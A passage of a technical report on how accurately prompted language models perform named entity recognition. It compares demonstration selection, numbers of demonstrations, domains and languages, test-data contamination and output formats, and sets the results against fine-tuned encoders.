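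Partly wrong demonstrations worked nearly as well as correct ones, as long as some correct entities remained and the entity lists did not get much shorter. For example, one demonstration sentence mentions the chemicals GABA (twice) and VIG. Replacing VIG with an unrelated chemical in the demonstration's answer does less harm than leaving VIG out, even though both versions miss VIG and the replacement also adds a false entity.

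A likely reason is that short lists make the model return fewer entities, just as extra null demonstrations made GPT-3 more likely to return nothing. However, this experiment scored only test sentences that contain at least one entity, so we can't tell from it whether demonstrations with long, partly wrong lists make a model return entities for sentences that have none.

The researchers also replaced each entity in the demonstration sentences with a random English word, such as "unmeliorated" for GABA, while the answer still listed the original names. In one version, they also shuffled all the words in the sentence. The model still did better than with no demonstrations. But when the answer listed ordinary words from the sentence, such as "brain" and "elevation", it did worse than with no demonstrations.

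So the demonstrations seem to have conveyed roughly what kind of thing to list and how much of it. This makes prompts more reliable, because a few labelling mistakes won't ruin them. But it may also make a precise rule harder to teach, since one carefully chosen example among ten may have little effect. For example, a single demonstration that includes "the" in "the president" might not visibly change the output. The experiment didn't test this, because it changed whole entities and not their boundaries.

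This is consistent with the political-text experiments, in which Mistral-7B readily adopted new labels once all the examples used them. Random errors differ from one another and leave the general pattern intact, while consistent relabelling creates a new pattern. To change a model's behaviour through demonstrations, it is probably best to change every relevant one.

*PICLe* found the same tolerance when the mistakes in the demonstrations came from a model's own labelling. Its method needs no human labels. A model labels 1,000 sentences, and a program clusters them by similarity. The model then processes each new sentence several times, with demonstrations from a different cluster each time, and checks the type of every entity it found. When Mistral labelled the sentences, the labels had an F1 of 45.8 and the final result was 57.1. Labels from GPT-3.5 were much better, at 62.7, but the final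 result was about the same, at 56.5.

By contrast, the choice of example sentences made a large difference. Mistral scored 46.4 with no demonstrations, but only 42.6 with ten chosen at random. With the most similar sentences from the full training set, it scored 63.2. The demonstrations had correct human labels in both cases.

### Choosing demonstrations for each input

Ma and colleagues found a smaller benefit from similar demonstrations on NER, with F1 rising from 53.2 with random sentences to 57.6. The usual method of finding similar demonstrations compares vectors for whole sentences, which isn't ideal for NER. The names and the words next to them show what to extract, but two sentences can be similar in topic and phrasing and share no names.

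Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Better Than You Think*, use the labels of the training set to find more useful demonstrations. Their method, DEER, works as follows:

1. A program counts how often each training token is part of an entity, how often it is context (within two tokens of an entity), and how often it is neither. In the NCBI-disease data, "cancer" is part of an entity 98.2% of the time. For "of", the figures are 3.3% entity, 17.4% context and 79.3% neither.
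2. Each token t gets a weight W(t) = P(entity) + P(context) + 0.01 × P(neither). This is about 0.98 for "cancer" and 0.21 for "of". A token that never occurs in the training data gets a weight of 1.
3. To compare a new sentence with a training sentence, the program adds up the weights of the tokens they share. It then adds the similarity of their sentence vectors, which it builds from token vectors with the same weights.
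4. The eight training sentences with the highest totals go into the prompt, and the model makes a first attempt.
5. The program looks for likely mistakes in this attempt and asks the model about each one, with short excerpts from the training data as examples.

In the last step, the program checks for three kinds of suspicious token: new words in a context where entities often appear, words that were usually entities in the training data but that the model left out, and words at the edge of an entity the model returned.

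One test sentence describes mutations "in the ataxia - telangiectasia gene in a sporadic T - cell leukaemia". A search that treats all tokens alike can match it with a sentence that shares only "of", "the" and "in", while DEER finds one that also mentions ataxia-telangiectasia. The model first returned ataxia-telangiectasia but missed the leukaemia. Because "leukaemia" does not occur in the training data, DEER prompted the model to check whether it could be a disease, and then whether "sporadic" belonged to the name. The model then added "sporadic T - cell leukaemia".

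The table gives the average exact-match F1 over five NER datasets, with eight demonstrations per sentence.

| Model | Similar sentences | DEER, steps 1 to 4 | DEER, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.8 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.9 | 79.5 | 80.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of one to three points, so a gain on one dataset could easily be chance. But the full method beat ordinary retrieval in all twenty combinations of model and dataset, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gain depended on the label statistics. When Bai and colleagues gave every token the same weight, GPT-4o averaged 77.8, no better than with ordinary sentence similarity.

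The method also helps with names that do not occur in the training data. On NCBI-disease, it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 70.3 to 81.0 for new diseases that contain at least one new word, a much larger gain than for diseases that occur in the training data (88.7 to 91.4). The words around a name can evidently help the model even when the name is new.

DEER needs labelled data. In the main experiments it drew on more than 5,000 training sentences per dataset, and BERT fine-tuned on the same sentences averaged 80.3, about the same as GPT-4o with DEER. With only 16 labelled sentences from NCBI-disease, DEER still raised GPT-4o's F1 from 70.3 to 75.7.

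### From ten demonstrations to 500

Early models could fit only a few dozen demonstrations into a prompt, and adding more often did not help. In the 2023 experiments by Ma and colleagues, F1 on relation extraction kept rising with more demonstrations, but F1 on NER levelled off or fell before the prompt was full. The scores of two open models with 13 billion parameters stopped improving or collapsed after only two to four demonstrations.

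Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with models that accept much longer prompts, using up to 500 demonstrations. They covered news (CoNLL-2003), social media (WNUT 2017) and two datasets about films and restaurants. In one version of the experiment, they drew a single random set of demonstrations and used it for every test sentence. In the other, they searched the training data for the sentences that had the most words in common with each test sentence. These are GPT-4o's F1 scores, averaged over the four datasets:

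| Demonstrations | Random | Similar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | – | – |
| 10 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 1.2 |

Similar demonstrations brought most of their benefit by about 100, though GPT-4o still gained 2.6 points from 100 to 500. Random demonstrations improved more steadily and nearly caught up by 500. This is useful to know because 500 random demonstrations require 500 labelled sentences, while the search for similar ones used the entire training set.

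The comparison with BERT, fine-tuned on each full training set, depends heavily on the model. This table shows F1 with 500 random demonstrations.

| Model | News | Social media | Films | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.5 | 55.3 | 68.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.2 | 58.0 | 72.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 57.5 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.7 | 52.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.9 | 35.6 | 64.7 | 72.8 |
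| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 33.2 | 64.8 | 69.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.9 | 50.3 | 61.2 | 78.8 |

The four larger models beat BERT in every domain, except that Llama-3.1-70B did not beat it on restaurants. The two small models beat BERT only on films, and they were about 15 points behind it on social media.

BERT was a fairly weak baseline, however. Zhang and colleagues trained the base version with the same settings on every dataset, and GPT-4o beat it on films with only five random demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations, GPT-4o scored slightly above the best published result they list for films (71.2) but well below the one for news (94.3). Its social media result is also a smaller reduction in labelled data than it seems, because BERT's training set there had only 1,000 sentences.

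Zhang and colleagues also observed that adding demonstrations helped models identify where an entity ends more than rewording a zero-shot instruction did, though they give no figures. In science and literature, models often had difficulty determining whether a title or a compound's name included an article or a long modifier. It makes sense that many consistent examples would convey such a boundary rule better than one or two.

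### Do more demonstrations make results more stable?

A higher average score doesn't show that results are stable. Testing stability would require drawing several random sets of, say, 100 demonstrations and comparing the F1 scores they produce. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison; they give a single score for each model, dataset and number of demonstrations. They report standard deviations, all less than half a point, only for BERT models trained on labels produced by a prompted model.

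The shrinking difference between random and similar demonstrations is encouraging, because if 500 random demonstrations work about as well as 500 matched to the sentence, it probably matters little which random 500 are used. But the difference shrinks partly because the two sets overlap more as they grow. On the social media dataset, 500 demonstrations are half of the training set, so a random set and a matched set will share about 250 sentences.

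A steady F1 can also hide large changes in what a model returns. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B on social media with random demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28.8 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| 400 | 48.4 | 24.3 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 23.2 | 35.6 |

Although F1 rose slowly, the model went from marking too many entities to marking very few. Recall divided by precision, which equals the number of entities returned relative to the number in the reference, fell from 1.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. This is a weak model on a hard dataset, but DeepSeek-V3 had a smaller shift of the same kind. Between 200 and 300 random demonstrations, its F1 on social media changed by only 0.3 points, while precision rose from 52.3 to 60.8 and recall fell from 56.1 to 48.3. Some of this may be noise, since the recall figures imply that the test sample contained fewer than 300 entities.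 Still, a user who needs high precision could not have chosen the better prompt from F1 alone.

Results from other tasks are mixed on whether adding demonstrations reduces sensitivity. In Lu and colleagues' classification experiments, adding demonstrations to GPT-2's prompt raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations, and this variation sometimes grew.

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict a number from ten others, with worked examples in the prompt. They measured how much the average error changed when they reversed the order of the examples or gave the ten inputs new names, such as "First_Variable" instead of "X0".

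| Change to the prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | 34% | 26% | 10% |
| New variable names | 26% | 28% | 29% |

Adding examples reduced the effect of their order but not the effect of the names. With a different distribution of input values, however, the effect of the names fell from 82% with ten examples to 6% with 500, so there was no consistent pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding examples does not generally make a model more robust. They also found that Llama-3-8B gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, which would help to explain why order matters. Predicting numbers is very different from extracting entities, though, and an example in the middle of a long NER prompt may still be useful if it contains the right disease.

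For extraction, more demonstrations clearly raise the average score, at least with large models. They may also make the result depend less on which examples the user picks, but none of these experiments measured that directly, and the balance between precision and recall can still shift. A user with a few hundred labelled sentences can check by setting some aside as a test set, drawing several random sets of demonstrations from the rest, and comparing precision, recall and F1 across them.

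## How accurate is prompting now, and does accuracy carry over to new domains?

In evaluations from 2026, prompted models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on international law and Latin, but did clearly worse on biomedical abstracts and on German, Japanese and Hindi text. Much of the variation in these results comes from how unusual the annotation rules were, how much labelled data the fine-tuned models had, and which models the researchers prompted.

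### Law and Latin, where prompting did best

*IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) tested nine large models on sentences from the International Court of Justice, the UN Security Council and the European Court of Human Rights. The task covers seven entity types, including treaties, resolutions and domestic laws. Every prompt contained full definitions of the types, and the scores are exact-match micro-F1.

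| Model | F1, no demonstrations | F1, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Mistral Large | 78.4 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 75.7 |

For comparison, they fine-tuned two encoders on 2,110 labelled sentences. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored 84.9, and Legal-BERT, trained on legal text, scored 82.0. Given only five demonstrations, three models beat both encoders, though the best one's lead over XLM-RoBERTa is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

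The researchers picked the five demonstrations by hand to show difficult distinctions between types, such as treaties versus "soft law" (declarations and action plans that don't bind states). An instrument called a "Declaration" can be either, depending on its legal effect. Opus 4.6 scored 17.5 on soft law without demonstrations and 70.8 with them, while XLM-RoBERTa scored 42.3 after training on 140 labelled soft-law entities. The test set has only 37 such entities, so the scores are rough, but the improvement is too large to be noise.

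Opus 4.6 also had an advantage because it drafted the dataset's labels. A human then reviewed them, and 89.6% of the final entities are exactly as Opus wrote them. Where two boundaries were equally defensible, the reviewer may well have kept Opus's choice. This can't have helped enormously, since Opus ranked only fourth without demonstrations, but it may partly explain why Opus ranked first with them.

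The results on Latin look even better for prompting. Chan (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Named Entity Recognition of Classical Latin through LLM Prompting*, entered a competition whose test texts came from Tacitus, Pliny the Elder and Ovid. The prompts described each entity type and included three randomly chosen demonstrations. Under exact matching, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.8 with 11 types, compared with 71.4 for the next-best team, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.5 with 28 types, compared with 38.4.

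The organisers had released only 86 labelled entities, though, so nobody could train a model on the task in the normal way. Chan also fine-tuned a Latin encoder, LaBERTa, on other people's Latin datasets. It scored 74.9 on the version with 11 types, but those datasets covered only three of them. Prompting is a good choice when suitable training data doesn't exist, but this competition doesn't show whether it would beat an encoder that had such data.

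### Biomedical text, where encoders have plenty of data

*Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER* (Ye and Mitchell, 2026) compares prompted models with fine-tuned encoders on five datasets: NCBI-disease, BC5CDR, MedMentions (abstracts with 21 types of biomedical concept), a set of synthetic hospital discharge summaries, and a set of reports of adverse reactions to vaccines. The prompted models are fairly old. Llama-3.1-8B dates from July 2024, the GPT-4o version from August 2024, Phi-4 from December 2024, and Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-3.1 from March 2025.

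Each prompt contained one, three, five or ten complete labelled documents, chosen automatically for their similarity to the document to be tagged. The model had to copy that document's text and insert tags. On BC5CDR, Mistral had the best prompted score, 77.0, with ten labelled documents in the prompt. BioLinkBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical abstracts, scored 94.0. On the other four datasets, the best prompted model was 10 to 15 points behind the best encoder.

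Newer models have narrowed this gap. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 scored 85 on 100 BC5CDR abstracts when the prompt included the full annotation guidelines, about halfway between the scores of Mistral and BioLinkBERT.

The encoders learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled documents. To test both methods with fewer, Ye and Mitchell gave them small parts of the MedMentions training set and scored them on 40 test abstracts. Mistral still got ten demonstrations per prompt, but the program could choose them only from the smaller set.

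| Labelled abstracts available | Mistral, prompted | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| 40 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| 100 | 45.4 | 50.2 |

Prompting Mistral beat PubMedBERT with 20 or 40 abstracts but lost with 100. The extra abstracts barely helped Mistral because they could only provide slightly better matches for its ten demonstrations, while PubMedBERT learned from all of them. A prompt with all 100 might have kept Mistral ahead for longer, since GPT-4o gained a lot from hundreds of demonstrations in other experiments. The crossover point will also differ between tasks. With 21 entity types, 20 abstracts contain few examples of each, which gives an encoder little to learn from. The 2022 comparison with GPT-3 had one type per dataset, and 100 sentences were enough for the encoders to win.

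More demonstrations made some of the weaker models much worse at following the format. Gemma-3-12B gave unusable answers for 5.0% of MedMentions abstracts with one demonstration and 47.9% with ten. On NCBI-disease, Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 4.0% to 29.3%. Some of the unusable answers had broken formatting, some repeated the abstract with no tags, and others put all the annotations at the end. For Mistral and GPT-4o, at most 2.8% of answers were unusable on any dataset.

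Ye and Mitchell left unusable answers out of the F1 calculation, so the weaker models' scores are too high. Gemma's F1 on MedMentions with ten demonstrations was 32.9. If we count its unusable answers as empty and assume those abstracts contained a typical number of entities, its F1 drops to about 20.

When Ye and Mitchell gave Llama stricter instructions, telling it to preserve the text exactly, including typos, and add only tags, the number of usable answers on 40 abstracts fell from 33 to 23. This is a failure of controllability, although in a small and now outdated model. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 followed the format every time on NCBI-disease, but its F1 with ten demonstrations was 65.4, practically the same as the smaller model's 65.3. Following the format and finding the right entities seem to be largely separate abilities.

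The researchers also replaced the human labels with labels from other models. When these labels had an F1 of only 50, Mistral usually scored close to what it had with good labels, while BioLinkBERT lost 20% to 30% of its performance after training on them. BioLinkBERT had started from a higher score and was still ahead for three of the four sources of bad labels, although Ye and Mitchell present Mistral's smaller loss as an advantage of prompting. Prompting pulled ahead only when the labels were worse still.

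*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a rare subject. Its 317 abstracts concern prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and are labeled for symptoms, tests, treatments and other entity types. With 15 types and no demonstrations, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 71.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 64.9. W2NER, a supervised model trained on 247 of the abstracts, scored 81.9. The two human annotators agreed at an F1 of 81.8, so W2NER matched the reference labels about as closely as the annotators matched each other.

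Gemma lost points mostly by missing entities. With a finer set of 31 entity types, its precision was 80.1 and its recall was 59.7, compared with 78.9 and 80.1 for a fine-tuned PubMedBERT. A researcher could trust most of the entities it found but would still have to read the abstracts to find the rest. These scores cover only continuous entities that don't overlap. On nested and interrupted entities, no prompted model reached 8, and even W2NER scored only about 14.

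### German, Japanese and Hindi

In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) collected 13 German datasets from nine domains, including finance, archaeology and Holocaust history. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50.4 and Gemma 4 12B averaged 50.7, so the commercial model had no advantage. Both averages exclude one dataset that was too small to split for training.

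Five randomly chosen demonstrations raised Gemma's average to 56.0, and fine-tuning raised it to 73.1. The other two open models reached similar averages after fine-tuning. Across the three models and twelve datasets, fine-tuning beat five demonstrations in 35 of 36 comparisons. The researchers didn't give GPT-5.4 mini demonstrations or test a larger commercial model, so we can't tell from these results how the best available models would do in German.

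The demonstrations raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by 6.1 points under exact matching, but by only 3.9 under a looser rule that accepts nearly identical strings. For Gemma, the gains were 5.3 and 2.5 points. So the models had often found the right entity without the demonstrations, and part of the benefit came from learning conventions such as whether to include "the" before the name of a court.

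The weakest result for prompting with reasonably large models comes from Japanese case reports of rare diseases. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with 113 entity types, which distinguish, for example, whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else and whether the doctor affirms it or rules it out. The prompt listed 109 of these types and contained no demonstrations. The best exact score among open models with up to 70 billion parameters was 21.8, compared with 76.4 and 80.3 for two fine-tuned BERT models.

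The task is unusually demanding, with an average of about 30 different pairs of label and text per sentence. But when Han and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 1,672 sentences, all eight with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 84.0 and 88.0, above both BERT models. The larger models must already have been able to read the Japanese and write long lists, but they couldn't get the labelling scheme from the prompt.

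Even that lead over BERT depended on how long the answers could be. With a limit of 900 tokens, the fine-tuned models' answers were cut off on about a fifth of the sentences, which contained half of all the entities. This put the models behind BERT under the looser of the study's two scoring rules. Anyone who evaluates a model on text dense with entities should check for cut-off answers before concluding that the model failed to find them.

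For Hindi, Mahesh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER*, report a best score of 19.1 with five demonstrations, compared with 67.5 for a multilingual BERT fine-tuned on 5,000 sentences. Every language model they tested had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the best had about one billion. The result is a reason for caution about prompting very small models, but it is not evidence about prompting large ones in Hindi.

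### Prompted and fine-tuned scores side by side

The table gives the best prompted score and the best score after training for each task. Under "matching", "span" means the position and type both had to be correct. "Wording" means the scorer compared only the text and type within each sentence, which is more lenient when a name occurs twice.

| Text | Types | Matching | Best prompted model (demonstrations) | F1 | Best trained model | F1 |
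|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin literature | 11 | span | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3) | 90.8 | LaBERTa | 74.9 |
| International law | 7 | span | Claude Opus 4.6 (5) | 87.3 | XLM-RoBERTa | 84.9 |
| BC5CDR | 2 | span | Mistral-Small-3.1 (10) | 77.0 | BioLinkBERT | 94.0 |
| NCBI-disease | 1 | span | GPT-4o (10) | 74.5 | BioLinkBERT | 89.1 |
| Prion diseases | 15 | span | Gemma-4-31B (0) | 71.4 | W2NER | 81.9 |
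| Discharge summaries | 3 | span | Mistral-Small-3.1 (10) | 68.0 | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 81.2 |
| Vaccine reports | 4 | span | GPT-4o (10) | 59.9 | PubMedBERT | 69.7 |
| German, 12 datasets | 4–16, one with 3 | wording | Gemma 4 12B (5) | 56.0 | Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7 |
| MedMentions | 21 | span | Mistral-Small-3.1 (10) | 50.9 | PubMedBERT | 63.9 |
| Japanese case reports | 113 | wording | MedGemma-27B (0) | 21.8 | Llama-3.3-70B | 88.0 |
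| Hindi news | 3 | span | Gemma-3-1B (5) | 19.1 | mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa | 67.5 |

Scores in different rows come from different texts, rules and models, so the order of the rows does not rank the domains. The gap within a row is more informative, but it also depends on how much effort went into each method. For example, the Latin encoder had unsuitable training data, and the Hindi language models were tiny. A demonstration is also a sentence in some rows and a complete document in others. No row compares the strongest commercial models of late 2026 with a well-trained encoder that had plenty of data. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, already have successors.

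### What predicts success?

Language alone is a weak predictor of accuracy, at least for languages that the model handles well. GPT-5.4 mini's scores on the German datasets ranged from 16.8 to 86.2, a gap larger than most of the differences between languages in the table. Latin had the best scores, though it has far less text online than German. The exception is a language whose script the model can barely write. Mahesh and colleagues found that two small models scored zero on Oriya even after fine-tuning, because they produced Roman or Hindi characters instead of Oriya ones.

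Subject matter is also a poor guide to accuracy. The models did about as well on archaeology and agriculture as on some general text, although Brinner and colleagues had expected specialised fields to be harder. Within German medical text, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1 on one dataset and 28.1 on another. The first labels things like drug names, doses and strengths, while the second labels "problems", "treatments" and "tests", which can be phrases of almost any length. The second score rose to 56.1 under the looser matching rule, so much of the problem was in finding where entities start and end.

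Within a single dataset, accuracy falls slightly as the number of entity types goes up. Going from 15 to 31 types on the prion abstracts lowered accuracy by less than half a point for GPT-5.4 and by three points for Gemma-4-31B. Going from 11 to 28 types on Latin lowered it by three and five points for Chan's two models. Between datasets, the number of types is barely related to accuracy. For GPT-5.4 mini on the German datasets, the rank correlation between number of types and F1 is about −0.15. Its best score was on a dataset with 13 types, and one of its worst was on the dataset with only three.

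A better predictor is whether the types match everyday categories with obvious boundaries. The German dataset with 13 types covers cities, rivers, mountains, companies and other things that most people could label without instructions. Every model did worst on the dataset labeled with roles in administrative procedures, such as "condition", which can cover several clauses. Brinner and colleagues also split that dataset's documents into sentences, which removed context that the labels depend on. Fine-tuning helped only a little on this dataset.

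The legal results show the same pattern within a single dataset. Averaged over the prompted models, F1 was 91.3 for resolutions, which have recognisable numbers, and 39.5 for soft law, where the model has to know an instrument's legal status. A model can therefore be nearly useless on one type despite a much higher overall score. Without demonstrations, Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 72.3 overall but only 9.8 on soft law.

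Newer models are usually better, but the improvement is less dependable than on most other tasks. In Ye and Mitchell's comparison, the gap between open models and the best encoder shrank with successive releases. But Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6 on law, and the open Gemma-4-31B beat GPT-5.4 on prion diseases. Medical training doesn't reliably help either. On the Japanese reports, without demonstrations, the medical version of Gemma scored 21.8 and the ordinary version 16.7, but a medical version of Llama scored only 4.3, compared with 15.9 for the original.

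### Does a result on one dataset hold on the next?

Users often choose a model because it did well on a published benchmark. We can test this habit with the German study, which ran the same four models on 13 datasets with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.4 mini came first on six datasets, Gemma on three, and Qwen and Ministral 8B on two each. If we rank the models on each dataset and correlate the rankings for every pair of datasets, the average correlation is only about 0.13, so the ranking on one dataset is very little help in predicting the ranking on another.

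This is partly because the four models are close in ability, so small differences can reverse their order. The five models in Ye and Mitchell's study differ much more. With five demonstrations, the same calculation over that study's five datasets gives an average correlation of about 0.66. Published scores can therefore help a user avoid a weak model, but they help little in choosing between good ones.

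Model rankings can also change within a dataset when the prompt changes. In the legal experiment, the correlation between the models' rankings without demonstrations and with five is only 0.33. Sonnet 4.6 rose from eighth to second, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from third to seventh. A team that chose a model from a zero-shot trial and then added demonstrations would have picked GPT-5.5, which was still a good choice, but would have wrongly ruled out Sonnet.

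The difficulty of a dataset carries over much better from one model to another. If we rank the 13 German datasets by F1 for each model, the average correlation between models is about 0.87. A very poor score from a cheap model on a new task would therefore be a good sign that similar models will also do poorly, though this may not hold for very different systems. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) examined methods for ranking datasets by model performance without labelled test data, across language tasks in general, and found that they were often unstable across architectures and domains.

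A small labelled sample can give a poor estimate of a model's score, even when it comes from the right source. Before the Latin competition, Chan tested Sonnet and Gemini on the 86 sample entities. Sonnet did better with 11 types and Gemini with 28, as in the official results, but the official scores were 6 to 16 points higher. With 86 entities, a few unusual names can shift the score by several points, and the sample also contained fewer kinds of entity than the test.

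Fine-tuned models also lose accuracy when they move between datasets. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) trained two generative models on one Luxembourgish dataset and tested them on another with similar entity types. They scored 31 and 45, compared with 34 and 47 when trained on the second dataset. The losses were small, probably because the entity types were similar, but the scores were low even without the change of dataset.

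### Have the models seen the test data?

CoNLL-2003 has been in circulation for more than twenty years, and BC5CDR and NCBI-disease for about ten. If a model's training data included labelled test sentences, its score may partly reflect memory. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, identifies several ways benchmark material can enter training data. The benchmark's makers may have taken it from the internet, later datasets may reuse it, and blogs and papers may quote it as an example.

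There is good evidence that leaked test questions affect results on other kinds of test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) studied MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Models became less accurate when the researchers reworded the questions, and the drop was largest in the subjects whose questions were most widely available online.

But a benchmark's age doesn't prove that it leaked into a model's training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed a word from test items and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the model restored 43% to 70% of the words exactly, but it could usually copy the word from the other sentence instead of recalling it from memory. When the researchers removed only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%. The model then restored words from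 an older, widely copied benchmark hardly more often than words from a newer one.

A leak could raise NER scores by letting the model remember the labels of particular test sentences or by teaching it the dataset's annotation rules, for example that "French" is miscellaneous. Knowing those rules is useful to someone who wants CoNLL-2003 labels, but not to a company with its own entity types and rules. In either case, such a company should expect a lower score than the benchmark suggests.

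Ye and Mitchell tried to find out whether Mistral had already seen their test data. They fine-tuned it on the MedMentions training set and then used labelled test abstracts as demonstrations, which raised F1 from 58 to 67. They argue that Mistral probably hadn't seen the test set before, since even this limited exposure helped so much. This argument is weak because the experiment only shows that correct answers in the prompt help. Exposure during pre-training could have a much smaller effect, raising the score by a point or two.

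On BC5CDR, the best prompted model in Ye and Mitchell's study scored 17 points below an encoder, so any leak of the test labels can't have given it anything close to the full answers. The labels for the legal and prion datasets are from 2026, and the models tested on them are very unlikely to have trained on those labels. GPT-5.5's score of 86.1 on the legal dataset is some of the best evidence that prompting can be accurate without leaked answers, especially because GPT-5.5 had no part in drafting the labels. The court documents are public, so it may have trained on the sentences, but it had to get the labelling scheme from the prompt.

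## How much control does a fixed output format give?

Prompted models sometimes break the output format or change text they should copy, failures that have little to do with recognising entities. Users can reduce such failures by asking for a format that models handle well. If they can also control how the model chooses its tokens, they can use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the format.

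### The same answer in five formats

Zhan and colleagues compared five output formats, shown here for "PU.1 acts on a myeloid PU.1 binding site", a simplified version of a sentence in their paper. PU.1 is a protein, and "myeloid PU.1 binding site" is a DNA site whose name includes the protein's name. JSON is a common notation for exchanging data between programs.

```
Inline brackets
[PU.1 protein] acts on a [myeloid [PU.1 protein] binding site dna]

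Inline XML
<protein>PU.1</protein> acts on a
<dna>myeloid <protein>PU.1</protein> binding site</dna>

JSON grouped by type
{"protein": ["PU.1", "PU.1"], "dna": ["myeloid PU.1 binding site"]}

JSON with occurrence numbers
[{"name": "PU.1", "type": "protein", "occurrence": 1},
 {"name": "myeloid PU.1 binding site", "type": "dna", "occurrence": 1},
 {"name": "PU.1", "type": "protein", "occurrence": 2}]

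JSON with character positions
[{"name": "PU.1", "type": "protein", "start": 0, "end": 4},
 {"name": "myeloid PU.1 binding site", "type": "dna", "start": 15, "end": 40},
 {"name": "PU.1", "type": "protein", "start": 23, "end": 27}]
```

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on each format in turn. They used two datasets with only flat (non-overlapping) entities and two with nested ones. Semin and colleagues compared similar formats by prompting alone, on NER in thirteen languages. The table gives average F1 for the fine-tuned models and F1 for two of the prompted models.

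| Format | Fine-tuned, flat | Fine-tuned, nested | Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline brackets | 91.9 | 82.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Inline XML | 91.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 74.3 |
| JSON grouped by type | 90.8 | 81.7 | not tested | not tested |
| JSON, plain list | not tested | not tested | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| JSON with occurrence numbers | 91.2 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
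| Character positions | 53.9 | 34.5 | 27.7 | 38.3 |

The datasets and scoring rules differ, so scores can only be compared within a column. Character positions did worst everywhere, because models are bad at counting characters. After fine-tuning, the other formats were within about a point of each other on flat entities and within three points on nested ones. With prompting, the best format depended on the model. Llama did slightly better with XML tags than with JSON, while GPT-5-mini did about five points worse with XML tags.

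Reasoning before answering helped most with character positions, the hardest format. When Semin and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning, its F1 rose from 73.3 to 84.3 with XML tags and from 19.1 to 69.8 with character positions. The model sometimes numbered the characters one by one in its reasoning, and on some inputs it reached the 16,384-token limit before answering.

Inline formats also produce longer answers, since the model has to repeat the whole text. For a text of n characters with m entities of average length l, Semin and colleagues estimate the length of an answer in their formats as

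XML tags: n + 28m

JSON list: 13 + m(29 + l).

Their average NER text has 112 characters and 1.9 entities of 8.8 characters each, so tagging the text takes about 165 characters and listing its entities takes about 85. The difference is much larger for a long document with few names.

### GPT-NER, an early answer

In *GPT-NER*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) prompted an instruction-tuned GPT-3 to copy each sentence with "@@" before every entity and "##" after it, as in "@@Columbus## is a city". The markers don't show an entity's type, so each query asked for only one type, and a CoNLL-2003 sentence took four queries. The 4,096-token limit also left no room in a single prompt for descriptions and demonstrations of every type. With separate queries, the model can mark a protein inside a DNA site without nesting the markers.

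With 32 demonstrations and 100 test sentences from CoNLL-2003, this format scored 92.7. Writing one tag per word scored 29.8, and listing each entity with its position scored 38.7. GPT-3 often wrote the wrong number of tags and confused word positions with character positions. The differences in score are much larger than any that researchers found from rewording an NER instruction.

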